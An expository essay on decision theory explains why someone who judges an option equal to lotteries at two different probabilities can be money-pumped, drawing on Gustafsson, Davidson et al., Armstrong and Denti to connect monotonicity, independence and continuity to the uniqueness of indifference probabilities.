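# Why an option judged equal to lotteries at two different probabilities exposes its holder to a money pump

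## Lotteries, indifference and the probability that makes two options equal

In decision theory, an indifference probability is the chance of winning a prize that someone considers exactly as good as having a particular thing for certain. Someone who prefers $1,000 to a weekend trip, and the trip to nothing, would probably give up the trip for a 99% chance of the $1,000 but keep it if the chance were only 1%. If they consider a 50% chance exactly as good as the trip, their indifference probability for the trip is 50%.

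Economists use such probabilities to measure how much people value things. According to expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, a rational person has only one such probability for the trip, as long as the lottery still pays either $1,000 or nothing. Someone who judges the trip exactly as good as a 50% chance of $1,000, and also exactly as good as a 60% chance, can be led through swaps they find acceptable to trade the 60% chance for the 50% chance and get nothing in return. Philosophers call this sort of argument a money pump.

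### Ranking options and lotteries

Let A be the $1,000, B the trip and C nothing. The lottery ApC gives A with probability p and C otherwise. So A0.5C is a coin toss for $1,000, A0.6C is a 60% chance of it, and A1C is the $1,000 itself. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022), a short book that defends expected utility theory, uses the same notation.

A person strictly prefers one option to another if they rank it higher. The person here strictly prefers the $1,000 to the trip, and the trip to nothing. A person is indifferent between two options if they rank them as exactly equally good. Someone who is indifferent between the trip and a coin toss for $1,000 would not consider it a loss to trade either for the other. Indifference is a definite opinion, so someone who has no idea how the trip compares with the coin toss is not indifferent between them. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955),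 in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, assumed that for any two options exactly one of three things is true: the person prefers the first, prefers the second, or finds them equal. They conceded that this might look excessive, since it may make no sense to ask whether the Venus de Milo is better than *Don Giovanni*, but replied that the theory covers only sets of options that the person can compare.

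Transitivity is the principle that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. For example, if the trip is at least as good as a coin toss for $1,000, and the coin toss is at least as good as $400 in cash, then the trip is at least as good as $400 in cash.

Monotonicity is the principle that a person strictly prefers a higher chance of the better of two prizes to a lower chance of it. Anyone who prefers $1,000 to nothing should prefer a 60% chance of it to a 50% chance. Davidson and colleagues describe an apparent counterexample, Mr. A., who is dining out with a friend. He would rather pay the bill than let his friend pay it, but he would much rather toss a coin for it. So he prefers a 50% chance of the outcome he likes better to a 100% chance. Presumably he values the toss itself, for its fairness or its fun, in which case paying after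 a toss and simply paying are different outcomes for him. The person with the trip cares only about whether they end up with the money, the trip or nothing.

A sweetening of an option is that option made slightly better for certain, and a souring is the option made slightly worse for certain. The trip plus $5 is a sweetening of the trip, and the trip with a $5 booking fee is a souring. Lotteries can be sweetened too. A coin toss for $1,000 with $5 added pays either $1,005 or $5, so the person is $5 better off however the coin lands. Gustafsson uses sourings to state the assumption that anyone who strictly prefers X to Y would still prefer X after paying some amount for it, perhaps a tiny one. Without that assumption, a person could escape money pumps by preferring never to pay for anything.

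The certainty equivalent of a lottery is the sure sum of money that a person finds exactly as good as the lottery. If the person finds $400 exactly as good as a coin toss for $1,000, their certainty equivalent for that toss is $400. It can differ from the average payout, which here is $500. Bonanno (2015), in a textbook on game theory, calls people risk averse if they prefer the average payout for certain to the lottery itself, as this person does, and adds that people can be rational whether or not they are risk averse.

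### How an analyst finds the probability

An analyst finds an indifference probability by holding the sure option fixed and varying the chance of winning the lottery, rather than varying the sure sum against a fixed lottery, as for a certainty equivalent. Suppose the analyst offers the person a choice between the trip and a chance of $1,000. The person takes the lottery when the chance is 90%, keeps the trip at 10%, takes the lottery at 70% and keeps the trip at 30%. At 50% they say that the two are equally good, and the analyst writes down p = 0.5.

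Blavatskyy calls this the probability-equivalent method. Health economists call it the standard gamble and apply it to states of health. YHEC's *Standard gamble* (2016), a reference page from a health economics consultancy, describes a choice between a certain number of years in some state of health, guaranteed, and a gamble that brings either the same number of years in full health or immediate death. The analyst changes the chance of death until the respondent is indifferent between the two.

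All this relies on people's word that two options are equal. Their choices are weaker evidence, because someone who is indifferent still has to take one option, and taking it looks the same as preferring it. In experiments at Harvard that Davidson and colleagues discuss, Mosteller and Nogee addressed this by repeating offers. They let subjects bet 5 cents against a larger sum, say 25 cents, and adjusted the odds to find the offer that a subject accepted half the time, which they counted as equal to not betting. Davidson and colleagues thought it more plausible to treat preference and indifference as dispositions that a person has over a period of time, with particular choices as evidence for them.

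The procedure also assumes that the person believes the stated odds. Davidson and colleagues imagine a Mr. C., who wins 25 cents if he draws a spade from a full pack of cards and loses 5 cents if he draws anything else. He accepts this bet as often as he refuses it. If he thinks his chance of winning is one in four, the step from nothing to a 25-cent gain matters three times as much to him as the step from a 5-cent loss to nothing. If he thinks spades are unlucky for him and puts his chance at one in six, the same behaviour means that it matters five times as much. This complication doesn't arise with the trip, because the person accepts the stated chances.

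### What the probability measures

Analysts look for the probability that makes two options equal because a ranking is often not enough to settle a decision. Davidson and colleagues give the example of Wright, a congressman with a bill for federal aid to education that includes a clause against racial discrimination. He estimates that the full bill has one chance in three of passing, and that without the clause it is practically certain to pass. He likes the full bill best, then the weakened bill, then defeat. To decide which bill to push for, he also needs to know how much better the full bill is than the weakened one, compared with how much better the weakened one is than defeat.

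An indifference probability gives him this comparison. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, showed that if someone's preferences over lotteries satisfy certain axioms, then one can give every outcome a number, its utility, such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The zero and the unit of the scale are conventions, as they are for longitude, so one is free to put the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0. With A at 1 and C at 0, the expected utility of ApC is

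p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

If B is exactly as good as ApC, it must have the same utility, so the utility of B is p as well.

A person whose indifference probability for the trip is 0.5 values it at 0.5, halfway between nothing and $1,000. They would keep the trip rather than take a 40% chance of the money, but would give it up for a 70% chance. If Wright likewise puts the weakened bill halfway between defeat and the full bill, he should drop the clause, because the weakened bill has a utility of 1/2 and the gamble on the full bill has an expected utility of only 1/3. Davidson and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 2, which changes the figures to 1 and 2/3 but not the advice to Wright.

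In an example of Bonanno's, a person ranks five outcomes, with two tied for second place and two tied for last. An analyst assigns utility 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the two worst, then asks the person for the indifference probability of a second-place outcome. The person answers 0.4, and this one answer lets the analyst predict their choice from any set of lotteries over the five outcomes. But the prediction works only if no other answer is correct. If 0.5 were just as correct, the analyst could not say whether the person would give up a second-place outcome for a 45% chance of the best one.

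### The money pump

The classic money pump relies on a cycle of strict preferences. Davidson and colleagues published the first example, and credited Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation with inspiring it. Their Mr. S. can be a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers full professor to associate because the prestige outweighs the small difference in pay, and associate to assistant for the same reason. But he prefers assistant to full professor because the difference in pay is then large enough to outweigh the difference in rank.

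Suppose Mr. S. is about to become an assistant professor. The department head remarks that Mr. S. would rather be an associate professor, and offers to arrange it for a small consideration. Mr. S. pays him $25. The department head then offers the full professorship, which Mr. S. likes better still, and Mr. S. pays another $25. He is walking away, well satisfied, when the department head realises that Mr. S. would rather be an assistant professor than a full one, and offers to arrange that too. The 1955 story breaks off there. If Mr. S. pays a third time, he has the job he started with and is $75 poorer, and the department head can begin again. (In the retelling that opens *Money-Pump Arguments*, the bribes are $20 each and the victim loses $60 in a round.)

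Davidson and colleagues may not have meant their example of Mr. S. to be about losing money. Their main complaint is that he cannot make a rational choice, because whichever job he picks, he prefers another. Gustafsson finds it unclear whether they wanted to show anything more. He traces the term "money pump" to Edwards, Lindman and Phillips (1965), in *Emerging technologies for making decisions*, a chapter in a psychology collection.

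The story doesn't meet Gustafsson's own definition of a money-pump argument. Such an argument for a requirement of rationality has to show that people who violate the requirement, but are otherwise rational, would in some possible situation pay for something they could have kept for free, even though they knew in advance what decisions they would face. Mr. S. hears of the offers one at a time, so he could fairly object that the department head knew more than he did, and losing money to someone who knows more need not be irrational.

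Davidson and colleagues also make a brief argument about indifference, on the same page as the department head example. They consider a series of options in which a person judges each one equal to the next, perhaps because the differences are too small to detect, but judges the first clearly better than the last. They point out that this person will exchange the first for the last through a series of swaps between options they judge equal, which is inconsistent with believing that the first is better. The person pays no bribes here, but still ends up with the worse option.

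### One trip, two probabilities

People can commit themselves to two indifference probabilities without noticing. Davidson and colleagues construct a case with four options, a, b, c and d, ranked from best to worst. Someone says that b is exactly as good as an even chance of a or c, and that c is exactly as good as an even chance of b or d. If a has value 1 and d has value 0, then c has half the value of b, and b is halfway between c and 1, so b is 2/3 and c is 1/3. So b should be exactly as good as a 2/3 chance of a, with d otherwise. But the person also says that b is exactly as good as a 3/5 chance of a, again with d otherwise. None of the three statements looks odd by itself, but Davidson and colleagues judge the combination irrational.

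The person with the trip says that B is exactly as good as A0.5C and also exactly as good as A0.6C. They mean both as exact equalities, not as the two ends of a rough estimate, and they have not changed their mind between the two statements. They also satisfy monotonicity, so given a choice between the two lotteries they would take the 60% chance, which conflicts with judging both equal to B.

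## The swaps that turn the better lottery into the worse one

Suppose the person with two indifference probabilities for the trip owns a ticket that gives a 60% chance of $1,000. A trader owns the trip and a ticket that gives a 50% chance of $1,000. The trader offers the trip for the 60% ticket, and the person agrees because they are indifferent between the two. The trader then offers the 50% ticket for the trip. The person is indifferent between these too, so they agree again. They now have a 50% chance of the money instead of a 60% chance, and the trader has given them nothing for the difference.

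### What the person loses

The loss is easiest to see if one draw decides both tickets. A machine picks a number from 1 to 100 at random. The 60% ticket pays $1,000 on any number from 1 to 60, and the 50% ticket pays $1,000 on any number from 1 to 50. The tickets pay the same amount except on the ten numbers from 51 to 60, where only the 60% ticket pays. So the two swaps never leave the person with more money, and on average they cost $100.

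If each ticket had a separate draw, the loss would be harder to see. The 60% ticket would have a 30% chance of winning while the 50% ticket lost, and the reverse would have a 20% chance, so the person could end up glad of the swaps. But their chance of winning would still have fallen by ten percentage points. Sharing a draw makes neither ticket better or worse if the person cares only about the prizes and their probabilities. *Preferences and Utility*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, includes this idea as an axiom nicknamed "no fun in gambling", under which an agent is indifferent between lotteries that give the same outcomes with the same probabilities.

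The two swaps don't yet guarantee a loss. On ninety of the hundred numbers, the person ends up with what they would have had by refusing both.

### Closing the loop

The trader can make the loss certain with a third offer, which returns the 60% ticket in exchange for the 50% ticket and $20. The person prefers the 60% ticket, and $20 is a small price for ten more winning numbers, so suppose they accept.

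| Trade | The person gives | The person gets | What the person thinks of the trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the 60% ticket | the trip | equally good |
| 2 | the trip | the 50% ticket | equally good |
| 3 | the 50% ticket and $20 | the 60% ticket | an improvement |

The person now has their original ticket and $20 less. The trader has the trip and the 50% ticket again, and $20 more. Whatever number the machine picks, the person is $20 worse off than if they had turned down every offer. All three trades must happen before the draw, because afterward the person would have no reason to pay for a better chance.

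The trader can now start again. Five rounds cost the person $100, and fifty cost $1,000, as much as the prize. But the later rounds require the extra assumption that the person's preferences stay the same as they get poorer. Someone who has lost $500 may care more about cash than about a weekend away, and may no longer think the trip is as good as either ticket. For another money pump, which costs its victim over $1,000,000, Gustafsson similarly assumes that the victim's preferences stay the same when all the options improve by the same small sum.

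The person would probably catch on after a round or two and stop trading, but they would already have paid $20 for a ticket they owned at the start. A more serious objection is that someone who knows about all three offers in advance might refuse the first one. Answering that objection requires a different sequence of offers.

### A cent for each swap

The person can rationally refuse either of the first two trades, because someone who is indifferent between two things has no reason to refuse a swap but no reason to accept it either. The person might keep the 60% ticket because swapping is a bother, and then the trader gets nothing. Gustafsson calls a money pump forcing if rationality requires the victim to go along with it at every step, so the three trades above are not forcing.

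The trader can give the person a reason to make the first two swaps by adding a cent to each. The trader first offers the trip and one cent in exchange for the 60% ticket. Since the person thinks the trip alone is as good as the ticket, they should prefer the trip with a cent added. The trader then offers the 50% ticket and another cent in exchange for the trip, and the person should prefer that too. Finally, the person pays $20 to trade the 50% ticket for the 60% ticket they started with. The person considers each of the three trades an improvement, but the trader has made $19.98.

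This version assumes that a cent is enough to break a tie, which is not true of everyone. It also assumes that the first cent doesn't change the second equivalence, so if the trip is exactly as good as the 50% ticket, the trip plus a cent should be exactly as good as the 50% ticket plus a cent. If a cent seems too small to matter, the trader can add $5 to each swap instead and still make $10.

Gustafsson reaches a similar result with small costs instead of small gifts. He considers anyone who prefers X to Y but thinks that Z is exactly as good as each of them. Here X is the 60% ticket, Y is the 50% ticket and Z is the trip. His reasoning goes as follows, with sums of money filled in:

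1. The person prefers the 60% ticket to the 50% ticket, and would still prefer it with a $20 fee.
2. They think the trip is as good as the 60% ticket without the fee, so they prefer the trip to the 60% ticket with the fee. They should prefer it by some margin, so suppose they would still prefer it with a $5 booking fee.
3. They think the 50% ticket is as good as the trip without the booking fee, so they prefer the 50% ticket to the trip with the booking fee.

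So the person prefers the 60% ticket with its fee to the 50% ticket, the 50% ticket to the trip with its fee, and the trip with its fee to the 60% ticket with its fee. These strict preferences form a cycle, like Mr. S.'s preferences among his three jobs.

Gustafsson admits a weakness in this reasoning. The second and third steps assume that if two options are equally good, adding a cost to one makes it worse than the other. This is a special case of transitivity, so someone who rejects transitivity could reject these steps too, and the reasoning partly assumes what it is supposed to prove. The first two trades in the table don't have this problem, because they rely only on what the person has already said about the trip and the tickets.

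### Strong, strict and weak pumps

Armstrong's LessWrong post *Money pumping* (2009) sorts money pumps into kinds and links each to an axiom of expected utility theory. It defines a money pump as a series of trades that returns the victim to where they started, in which the victim likes at least one trade and likes or is indifferent to the rest. The trader can charge for a trade the victim likes. By this definition, the two swaps that turn the 60% ticket into the 50% ticket are not a money pump alone, because the person ends up with a different ticket. They become one when the trader adds the third trade, which gives the person back the 60% ticket.

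A strong pump, in Armstrong's terms, leaves both sides with the same belongings and lotteries they started with, and no draw takes place in between, so the trader can repeat it at once. In a strict pump, the victim likes every trade. The three trades in the table form a strong pump but not a strict one, and the version with the cents is both. Armstrong suggests a similar trick, in which the trader adds a "tiny trinket" to each trade the victim is indifferent about and recovers the trinkets later. He says this doesn't work on everyone, because some people have odd preferences.

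Armstrong claims that people whose preferences are consistent, complete (they can compare any two options) and continuous are immune to strong pumps if and only if their preferences are transitive. His proof is short. In a strong pump, the victim moves along a chain of options that ends where it began. They consider each option at least as good as the one before, and at least one strictly better. Transitive preferences rule out such a chain, because the victim would have to consider some option strictly better than itself.

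The proof also has to work in the other direction, from a failure of transitivity to a pump. Suppose someone thinks that X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, but denies that X is at least as good as Z. If they can compare X and Z, they must strictly prefer Z. A trader can start them off with Z, swap it for Y, swap Y for X, and charge them to get Z back. For the person with the trip, Z is the 60% ticket, Y is the trip and X is the 50% ticket. The argument needs completeness because someone who couldn't compare X and Z would have no reason to pay for the last trade.

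Armstrong makes a parallel claim that a person is immune to strict strong pumps if and only if their strict preferences are transitive. The version with the cents is consistent with this claim because it adds new options, namely the trip plus a cent and the 50% ticket plus a cent or two, and the person's strict preferences form a cycle once these are included. Among the three original options, the person has only one strict preference, for the 60% ticket over the 50% ticket, which can't form a cycle on its own.

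A weak pump also leaves the victim with what they would have had if they had never traded, minus the money they paid, but some lotteries may have played out along the way. Armstrong builds on an example from Yudkowsky's *The Allais Paradox* (2008). Yudkowsky imagines someone who prefers $24,000 for certain to a 33 in 34 chance of $27,000, but prefers a 33% chance of $27,000 to a 34% chance of $24,000. At noon, Yudkowsky rolls a hundred-sided die, and the game ends with no prize if it shows more than 34. Otherwise, the setting of a switch at 12:05 determines the prize. Setting A pays $24,000, and setting B gives a 33 in 34 chance of $27,000.

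The switch starts at A. Before noon the player has a 34% chance of $24,000, and pays a cent to move the switch to B for a 33% chance of $27,000 instead. The die comes up 12, so the game goes on. Now A pays $24,000 for certain, and the player pays another cent to move the switch back. The switch is at A again and the player is two cents poorer. But Yudkowsky has already rolled the die, so he can't take another two cents without setting up a new game.

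These preferences violate independence, because the second pair of lotteries is the first pair with the same 66% chance of nothing added to each. They do not form a cycle. Armstrong claims that people who satisfy the other axioms are immune to weak pumps if and only if they also satisfy independence.

The pump against the person with the trip is strong and doesn't depend on independence. Many people have preferences like those of Yudkowsky's player and see nothing wrong with them. They may reject expected utility theory for that reason, but the three trades still give them a reason not to have two indifference probabilities for the trip.

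Armstrong told one reader that the work was original as far as he knew, but that he might be repeating known results. Another reader said it was just arbitrage, making a riskless profit from inconsistent prices. Armstrong didn't disagree, but replied that his results were still useful because they match each kind of pump to the axiom its victim violates. *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II* (2017), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, credits him with showing that immunity to a general form of money pump is necessary and sufficient for all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms except continuity. This slightly overstates his result, since he assumes completeness rather than deriving it from immunity.

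### Four claims that can't all be true

The trader makes money because four claims about the person are inconsistent:

1. They think the trip is exactly as good as a 50% chance of $1,000.
2. They think the trip is exactly as good as a 60% chance of $1,000.
3. They strictly prefer a 60% chance of $1,000 to a 50% chance, as monotonicity requires.
4. Their preferences are transitive.

Together, the first, second and fourth claims imply that they think the 50% chance is at least as good as the 60% chance, which contradicts the third claim.

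The first trade requires only that the person consider the trip at least as good as the 60% ticket, and the second only that they consider the 50% ticket at least as good as the trip. So the same offers would work on someone who thought the trip slightly better than the 60% ticket and slightly worse than the 50% ticket, though few people would say that. Judging the trip equal to both tickets sounds much more reasonable, but it commits the person to the same two trades.

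The person can escape by giving up any one of the four claims, most naturally one of the equivalences. If they decide that the trip is as good as a 50% chance, they prefer the 60% ticket to the trip and will refuse the first trade. If they settle on 60%, they will accept the first trade and refuse the second. If they withdraw both equivalences and settle on 55%, they will refuse both trades.

Howard and Abbas's textbook *Foundations of Decision Analysis* (2015) offers a comparison that fits this way out. People sometimes add a column of numbers from top to bottom, then from bottom to top, and get two different totals. They know they have made a mistake because the order of adding shouldn't affect the sum. Howard and Abbas want decision analysis to provide standards of this kind for decisions. Someone who arrives at 50% when they think about the trip one way, and at 60% when they think about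 it another way, is in a similar position. At least one answer is wrong, but the conflict doesn't reveal which, so they have to think again about how much they want the trip.

Denying monotonicity also stops the pump. If the person doesn't mind whether their chance is 50% or 60%, they won't pay $20 for the higher one. But then they have to say that ten extra chances in a hundred of winning $1,000 are worth nothing to them.

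The last response is to deny transitivity and keep all three judgements about the trip and the tickets. This makes the person's position consistent, in the sense that they no longer accept a principle that their judgements violate. But it doesn't protect them from the trader, because each of the three trades still looks acceptable to them on its own.

Someone might try to keep all four claims by saying that a 60% ticket they sold and bought back differs from one they never sold, perhaps because they enjoyed the trading. Armstrong grants that how the options are described matters. He imagines someone who pays to get rid of a risk because uncertainty makes them nervous, and says one can call this a pump or a service. He thinks most people see it as a service at the time and feel cheated afterwards, especially if it happens again.

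Gustafsson uses a stricter test, counting two outcomes as distinct only when it is rational to care about the difference between them. If any difference in description were enough, no choice could count as irrational, because people could always find some difference to explain it. He argues that it is not rational to care whether one could have kept a thing for free. Enjoyment of trading is a better excuse for spending the $20, since people can reasonably pay for fun, but it leaves their opinions about the trip and the two tickets as inconsistent as before.

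### Where two probabilities do no harm

A person can judge the trip equal to lotteries at two different probabilities without contradicting themselves if the lotteries have different prizes. Suppose they think the trip is exactly as good as a 60% chance of $1,000 and as a 30% chance of $3,000. On a scale where nothing has utility 0 and $1,000 has utility 1, the trip has utility 0.6. $3,000 must then have utility 2, because 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. So the person values $3,000 twice as much as $1,000, which is common enough among risk-averse people.

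A trader could get them to swap the 60% ticket for the trip and then the trip for the chance of $3,000, but couldn't charge them to swap back, because they think the two tickets are equally good. Also, neither ticket always pays at least as much as the other. If one draw decides both, the chance of $3,000 pays $2,000 more on numbers 1 to 30 and $1,000 less on numbers 31 to 60.

The losing prize can make the same kind of difference. A 50% chance of $1,000 with a $150 consolation prize may be exactly as good as a 60% chance of $1,000 with no consolation prize, and both exactly as good as the trip. That would mean $150 has a utility of 0.2 for this person.

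A person can also seem to give two answers when a lottery has more than one stage. For example, a ticket might have a 75% chance of leading to a second draw, which gives an 80% chance of the $1,000. Someone who thinks this ticket is as good as the trip may mention 80%, and may say 60% when the analyst asks about an ordinary ticket. But the two-stage ticket's overall chance of winning is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, so they have given the same answer twice.

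Finally, the two prizes may be equally good. Suppose a lottery gives either $1,000 in cash or $1,000 by bank transfer, and the person doesn't care which. They will think all such lotteries are equally good, whatever the chance of cash. If they also think a $1,000 cheque is as good as the cash, then it is as good as the lottery at 50%, at 60% and at any other probability. Monotonicity doesn't apply here, because neither prize is better than the other. The trader can keep swapping the cheque and the tickets, but the person will never pay $20 for a higher chance of cash.

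## Why there can be only one indifference probability

The trades in the last section work only on someone who prefers a 60% chance of $1,000 to a 50% chance. Nearly everyone does, but a critic could ask why they must. One answer is that independence implies monotonicity, the preference for a higher chance of the better prize. Independence is the principle that mixing two options with the same chance of a third does not change which of the two a person prefers. Given monotonicity and transitivity, the trip can have only one indifference probability, even if there is no trader to exploit a second.

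### Monotonicity from independence

For example, the person might draw one envelope at random from a box of five. One envelope holds $1,000 and the other four each hold a 50% ticket. The overall chance of getting the $1,000 is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so the box amounts to a 60% ticket. If someone replaces the cash with a fifth 50% ticket, the box amounts to a 50% ticket.

The two boxes differ in only one envelope, which holds $1,000 in the first box and a 50% ticket in the second. By independence, anyone who prefers $1,000 to a 50% ticket should prefer the first box, and so should prefer a 60% chance to a 50% chance.

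Independence also explains why a person should prefer $1,000 to a 50% ticket, which pays $1,000 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Having the $1,000 outright is like having a ticket that pays $1,000 either way. The two tickets pay the same on heads, and on tails the person prefers $1,000 to nothing.

The same two steps work for any probabilities p and q with p greater than q. The lottery ApC is equivalent to a chance r of A, and otherwise the lottery AqC, where

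r = (p − q) / (1 − q).

This gives the right total because r + (1 − r)q = p. For 0.6 and 0.5, r is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, or one envelope in five. The proof then runs as follows:

1. The person prefers A to C. Mixing each with a chance q of A gives A itself on one side and AqC on the other, so they prefer A to AqC.
2. Mixing each of those with a chance 1 − r of AqC gives ApC on one side and AqC on the other, so they prefer ApC to AqC.

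Lehmann uses this mixture in *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*. Denti splits the worse lottery instead in his MIT lecture notes, *Expected Utility* (2015). A 50% ticket is equivalent to a 5/6 chance of a 60% ticket and a 1/6 chance of nothing, because 5/6 × 0.6 = 0.5. Someone who prefers the 60% ticket to nothing should prefer having it for certain to having a 5/6 chance of it.

Both proofs assume, as the person with the trip does, that a two-stage lottery is equivalent to a one-stage lottery with the same overall chances.

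### At most one probability

The contradiction between 50% and 60% in the last section arises for any two different probabilities. Suppose B is exactly as good as both ApC and AqC, with p greater than q. Then AqC is at least as good as ApC by transitivity, but ApC is strictly better by monotonicity.

A single equality also determines how B compares with every other chance of A. If the trip is exactly as good as a 50% ticket, then a 55% ticket is better than the trip, because it is better than a 50% ticket, and a 45% ticket is worse. Gustafsson derives this general pattern from independence and transitivity. Someone who names both 50% and 60% must therefore judge a 55% ticket both better than the trip, since 55% is more than 50%, and worse than the trip, since 55% is less than 60%.

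The proof uses only the two equalities and the preference for a higher chance, so it doesn't assume that people can compare every pair of options. Someone who can't compare the trip with lotteries may have no indifference probability, but they can't have more than one.

### When there is no such probability

People can also lack an indifference probability even if they can compare every option. Gustafsson describes someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one candy bar to sudden death, but who won't accept any risk of sudden death for the chance of a second candy bar. He credits the example to the economist Armen Alchian. Let A be two candy bars, B one candy bar and C sudden death. This person prefers B to ApC for every p below 1 and prefers ApC to B when p is 1, so they aren't indifferent between the two at any probability.

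Preferences like these satisfy monotonicity as long as the person prefers a lower risk of death to a higher one. They violate continuity, which requires that B be worse than some lottery that gives A with probability less than 1 and C otherwise.

Denti shows how continuity guarantees that an indifference probability exists. The proof uses two sets of probabilities between 0 and 1. The first contains those at which the lottery is at least as good as the trip, and the second contains those at which the trip is at least as good as the lottery. If the person can compare any two options, every probability is in at least one of the sets. Neither set is empty, because the first contains 1 and the second contains 0. Continuity, in the form Denti uses, means that each set includes its boundary points. Two such sets can't cover the whole interval without overlapping, and at any probability in the overlap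 the lottery and the trip are equally good.

In the candy bar example, the first set contains only 1 and the second contains everything below 1. The second set doesn't include its boundary point, 1, so the preference switches there and no indifference probability exists.

A jump can also occur at the bottom of the scale. Lehmann imagines a patient who will die within weeks without surgery. The surgery will either give them a long and happy life or kill them immediately. The patient would rather live a few weeks than die at once, but values a long life so much more that they would choose surgery at any chance of success, however small. Lehmann doesn't think we can simply dismiss this patient as irrational, and compares the preference to Pascal's wager, where any chance of eternal bliss outweighs a finite loss.

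Gustafsson tries to show that such preferences are irrational, but he calls his argument only "almost a money-pump argument". The person with the candy bars would pay some fixed amount, say $1, to remove a one-in-a-billion risk of death, and the same amount to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk. An exploiter can make the risk as small as they like without lowering the price. Still, the person gets a slightly smaller risk of death for the dollar. Gustafsson grants that the requirement this person violates may be less plausible than the requirement not to pay for what one could have kept for free.

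Neither the patient nor the person with the candy bars gives two indifference probabilities for the same option and the same prizes. Lehmann's system allows both infinite differences in value and some violations of independence. It still implies that at most one probability makes a lottery equal to a given option, though it does not guarantee that there is one.

### How utility depends on uniqueness

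Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem lets an analyst use indifference probabilities as utilities, provided each option has exactly one. If the trip were equal to both a 50% and a 60% ticket, its utility would be both 0.5 and 0.6. Averaging the two wouldn't help, because a utility of 0.55 would rank the trip above the 50% ticket and below the 60% ticket, while the person judges it equal to both.

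The mathematicians Herstein and Milnor (1953) proved a more general version of the theorem, which covers any set of things that can be mixed in given proportions, such as lotteries. In Qin and Shubik's (2015) statement of the axioms, the person can rank everything in the set, and the ranking is continuous in the sense just described. The independence axiom is unusually weak. It requires that if two options are equally good, then mixing each of them half-and-half with the same third option gives two equally good mixtures.

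This weak axiom does not directly require a higher chance of the better prize to be better. Denti describes the proof from it as much harder and instead gives one from the full independence axiom. He starts with a set that has a best and a worst option. Independence implies that a higher chance of the best is always better, and continuity implies that every option is equal to some chance of the best. Denti then defines each option's utility as that chance, and notes in a footnote that the definition works only because the chance is unique.

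He uses uniqueness again to show that the utility of a mixture is the average of its outcomes' utilities. Suppose the trip is as good as a ticket with a 50% chance of $1,000, and a concert is as good as a 30% ticket. Independence lets us replace the trip and the concert with these tickets in a coin toss between them. The overall chance of $1,000 is then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.4, so the coin toss is as good as a 40% ticket. Since no other ticket is as good as the coin toss, its utility must be 0.4, the average of 0.5 and 0.3. If the trip were also as good as a 60% ticket, the same reasoning would give the coin toss a second utility of 0.45.

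No chance of $1,000 can match an option that is better than $1,000, so Denti's method is to find the chance of the better option that matches $1,000. If $1,000 is as good as a 50% chance of $3,000, then $3,000 has a utility of 1/0.5 = 2. This utility is also a single number only because exactly one chance matches.

### Uniqueness without independence

Many people reject independence because of choices like those of Yudkowsky's player in the last section, but they can still accept monotonicity. Gustafsson uses a dominance principle that applies only when one prize is a plainly worse version of another. Someone who prefers the original to the worse version should also prefer a chance of the original to the same chance of the worse version, with everything else unchanged.

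For money prizes, this principle is enough to show that the 60% ticket is better than the 50% ticket. With a shared draw, they differ only on ten numbers, where the 60% ticket pays $1,000 and the 50% ticket pays nothing, which is the same as $1,000 with $1,000 taken away. Gustafsson notes that the philosopher Lara Buchak, who defends a famous kind of preference that violates independence, accepts an even stronger dominance principle.

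Someone can violate independence and still have a single indifference probability. Suppose a person weights a chance p of the better prize by p², so that a 60% chance counts for 0.36. Let $1,000 have a value of 1 and nothing a value of 0. If the trip is worth 0.36 to this person, it is exactly as good as a 60% ticket for the $1,000. A 59% ticket is worth less, about 0.348, and a 61% ticket is worth more, about 0.372. Any weighting that always rises with the probability also allows only one indifference probability, because no two probabilities get the same weight.

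For this person, the trip's indifference probability, 0.6, no longer equals its value, 0.36. An analyst who assumed expected utility theory would take 0.6 as the value and make mistakes about other choices.

Suppose the person could have an upgraded trip worth 0.40. They prefer it to a 60% ticket, which is worth 0.36. Now compare two coin tosses:

- The first gives $1,000 on heads and a 60% ticket on tails. Overall this is an 80% chance of $1,000, worth 0.8² = 0.64.
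- The second gives $1,000 on heads and the upgraded trip on tails. On a common way of extending the rule to several prizes, the best prize gets the weight of its probability, here 0.25, and the trip gets the remaining 0.75. This makes the coin toss worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.55.

The person prefers the first toss, even though they prefer the upgraded trip to the ticket. This violates independence, but the trader with the two tickets can't exploit it.

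A different money pump of Gustafsson's can exploit this person. The person owns the first toss. Before the coin lands, a trader offers to leave them alone for $5. If they refuse and the coin lands tails, the trader will offer the upgraded trip in exchange for the 60% ticket. The person knows they would accept, which would in effect turn their toss into the second one. They like the second toss much less, so they pay the $5. Yet they could have kept the first toss for free by refusing both offers.

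Whether this second pump shows a failure of rationality depends on how one judges people who could resist the later offer but predict that they won't. Either way, establishing expected utility theory requires an argument like it, because the pump based on two equivalences works only against someone who judges the trip equal to lotteries at more than one probability. The person who squares probabilities has only one such probability for the trip.

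### People who look only at the worst outcome

The remaining way to avoid the proof is to deny monotonicity. Someone might do this by ranking every lottery by its worst possible outcome. A ticket for $1,000 might pay nothing whether the chance of winning is 1% or 99%, so this person thinks every such ticket is exactly as good as nothing. In symbols, they judge C equal to ApC for every p below 1.

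Only C gets more than one indifference probability this way. The trip has none, because it is better than nothing and therefore better than every ticket short of certainty.

This ranking is transitive, and the person avoids the money pump. A trader can give them a 1% ticket in exchange for their 99% ticket, and they won't pay anything to reverse the swap because they consider the two tickets equally good. But they have still lost a great deal. If one draw from 1 to 100 decides both tickets, the 99% ticket pays on numbers 1 to 99 and the 1% ticket pays only on number 1. The swap costs them $1,000 on numbers 2 to 99 and makes no difference on 1 and 100.

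They would also sell the 99% ticket for a cent, because a cent for certain has a better worst outcome than a ticket that might pay nothing. The sale isn't a money pump, since the person comes out a cent ahead if number 100 is drawn, but few people would want to follow a rule that leads to such a sale.

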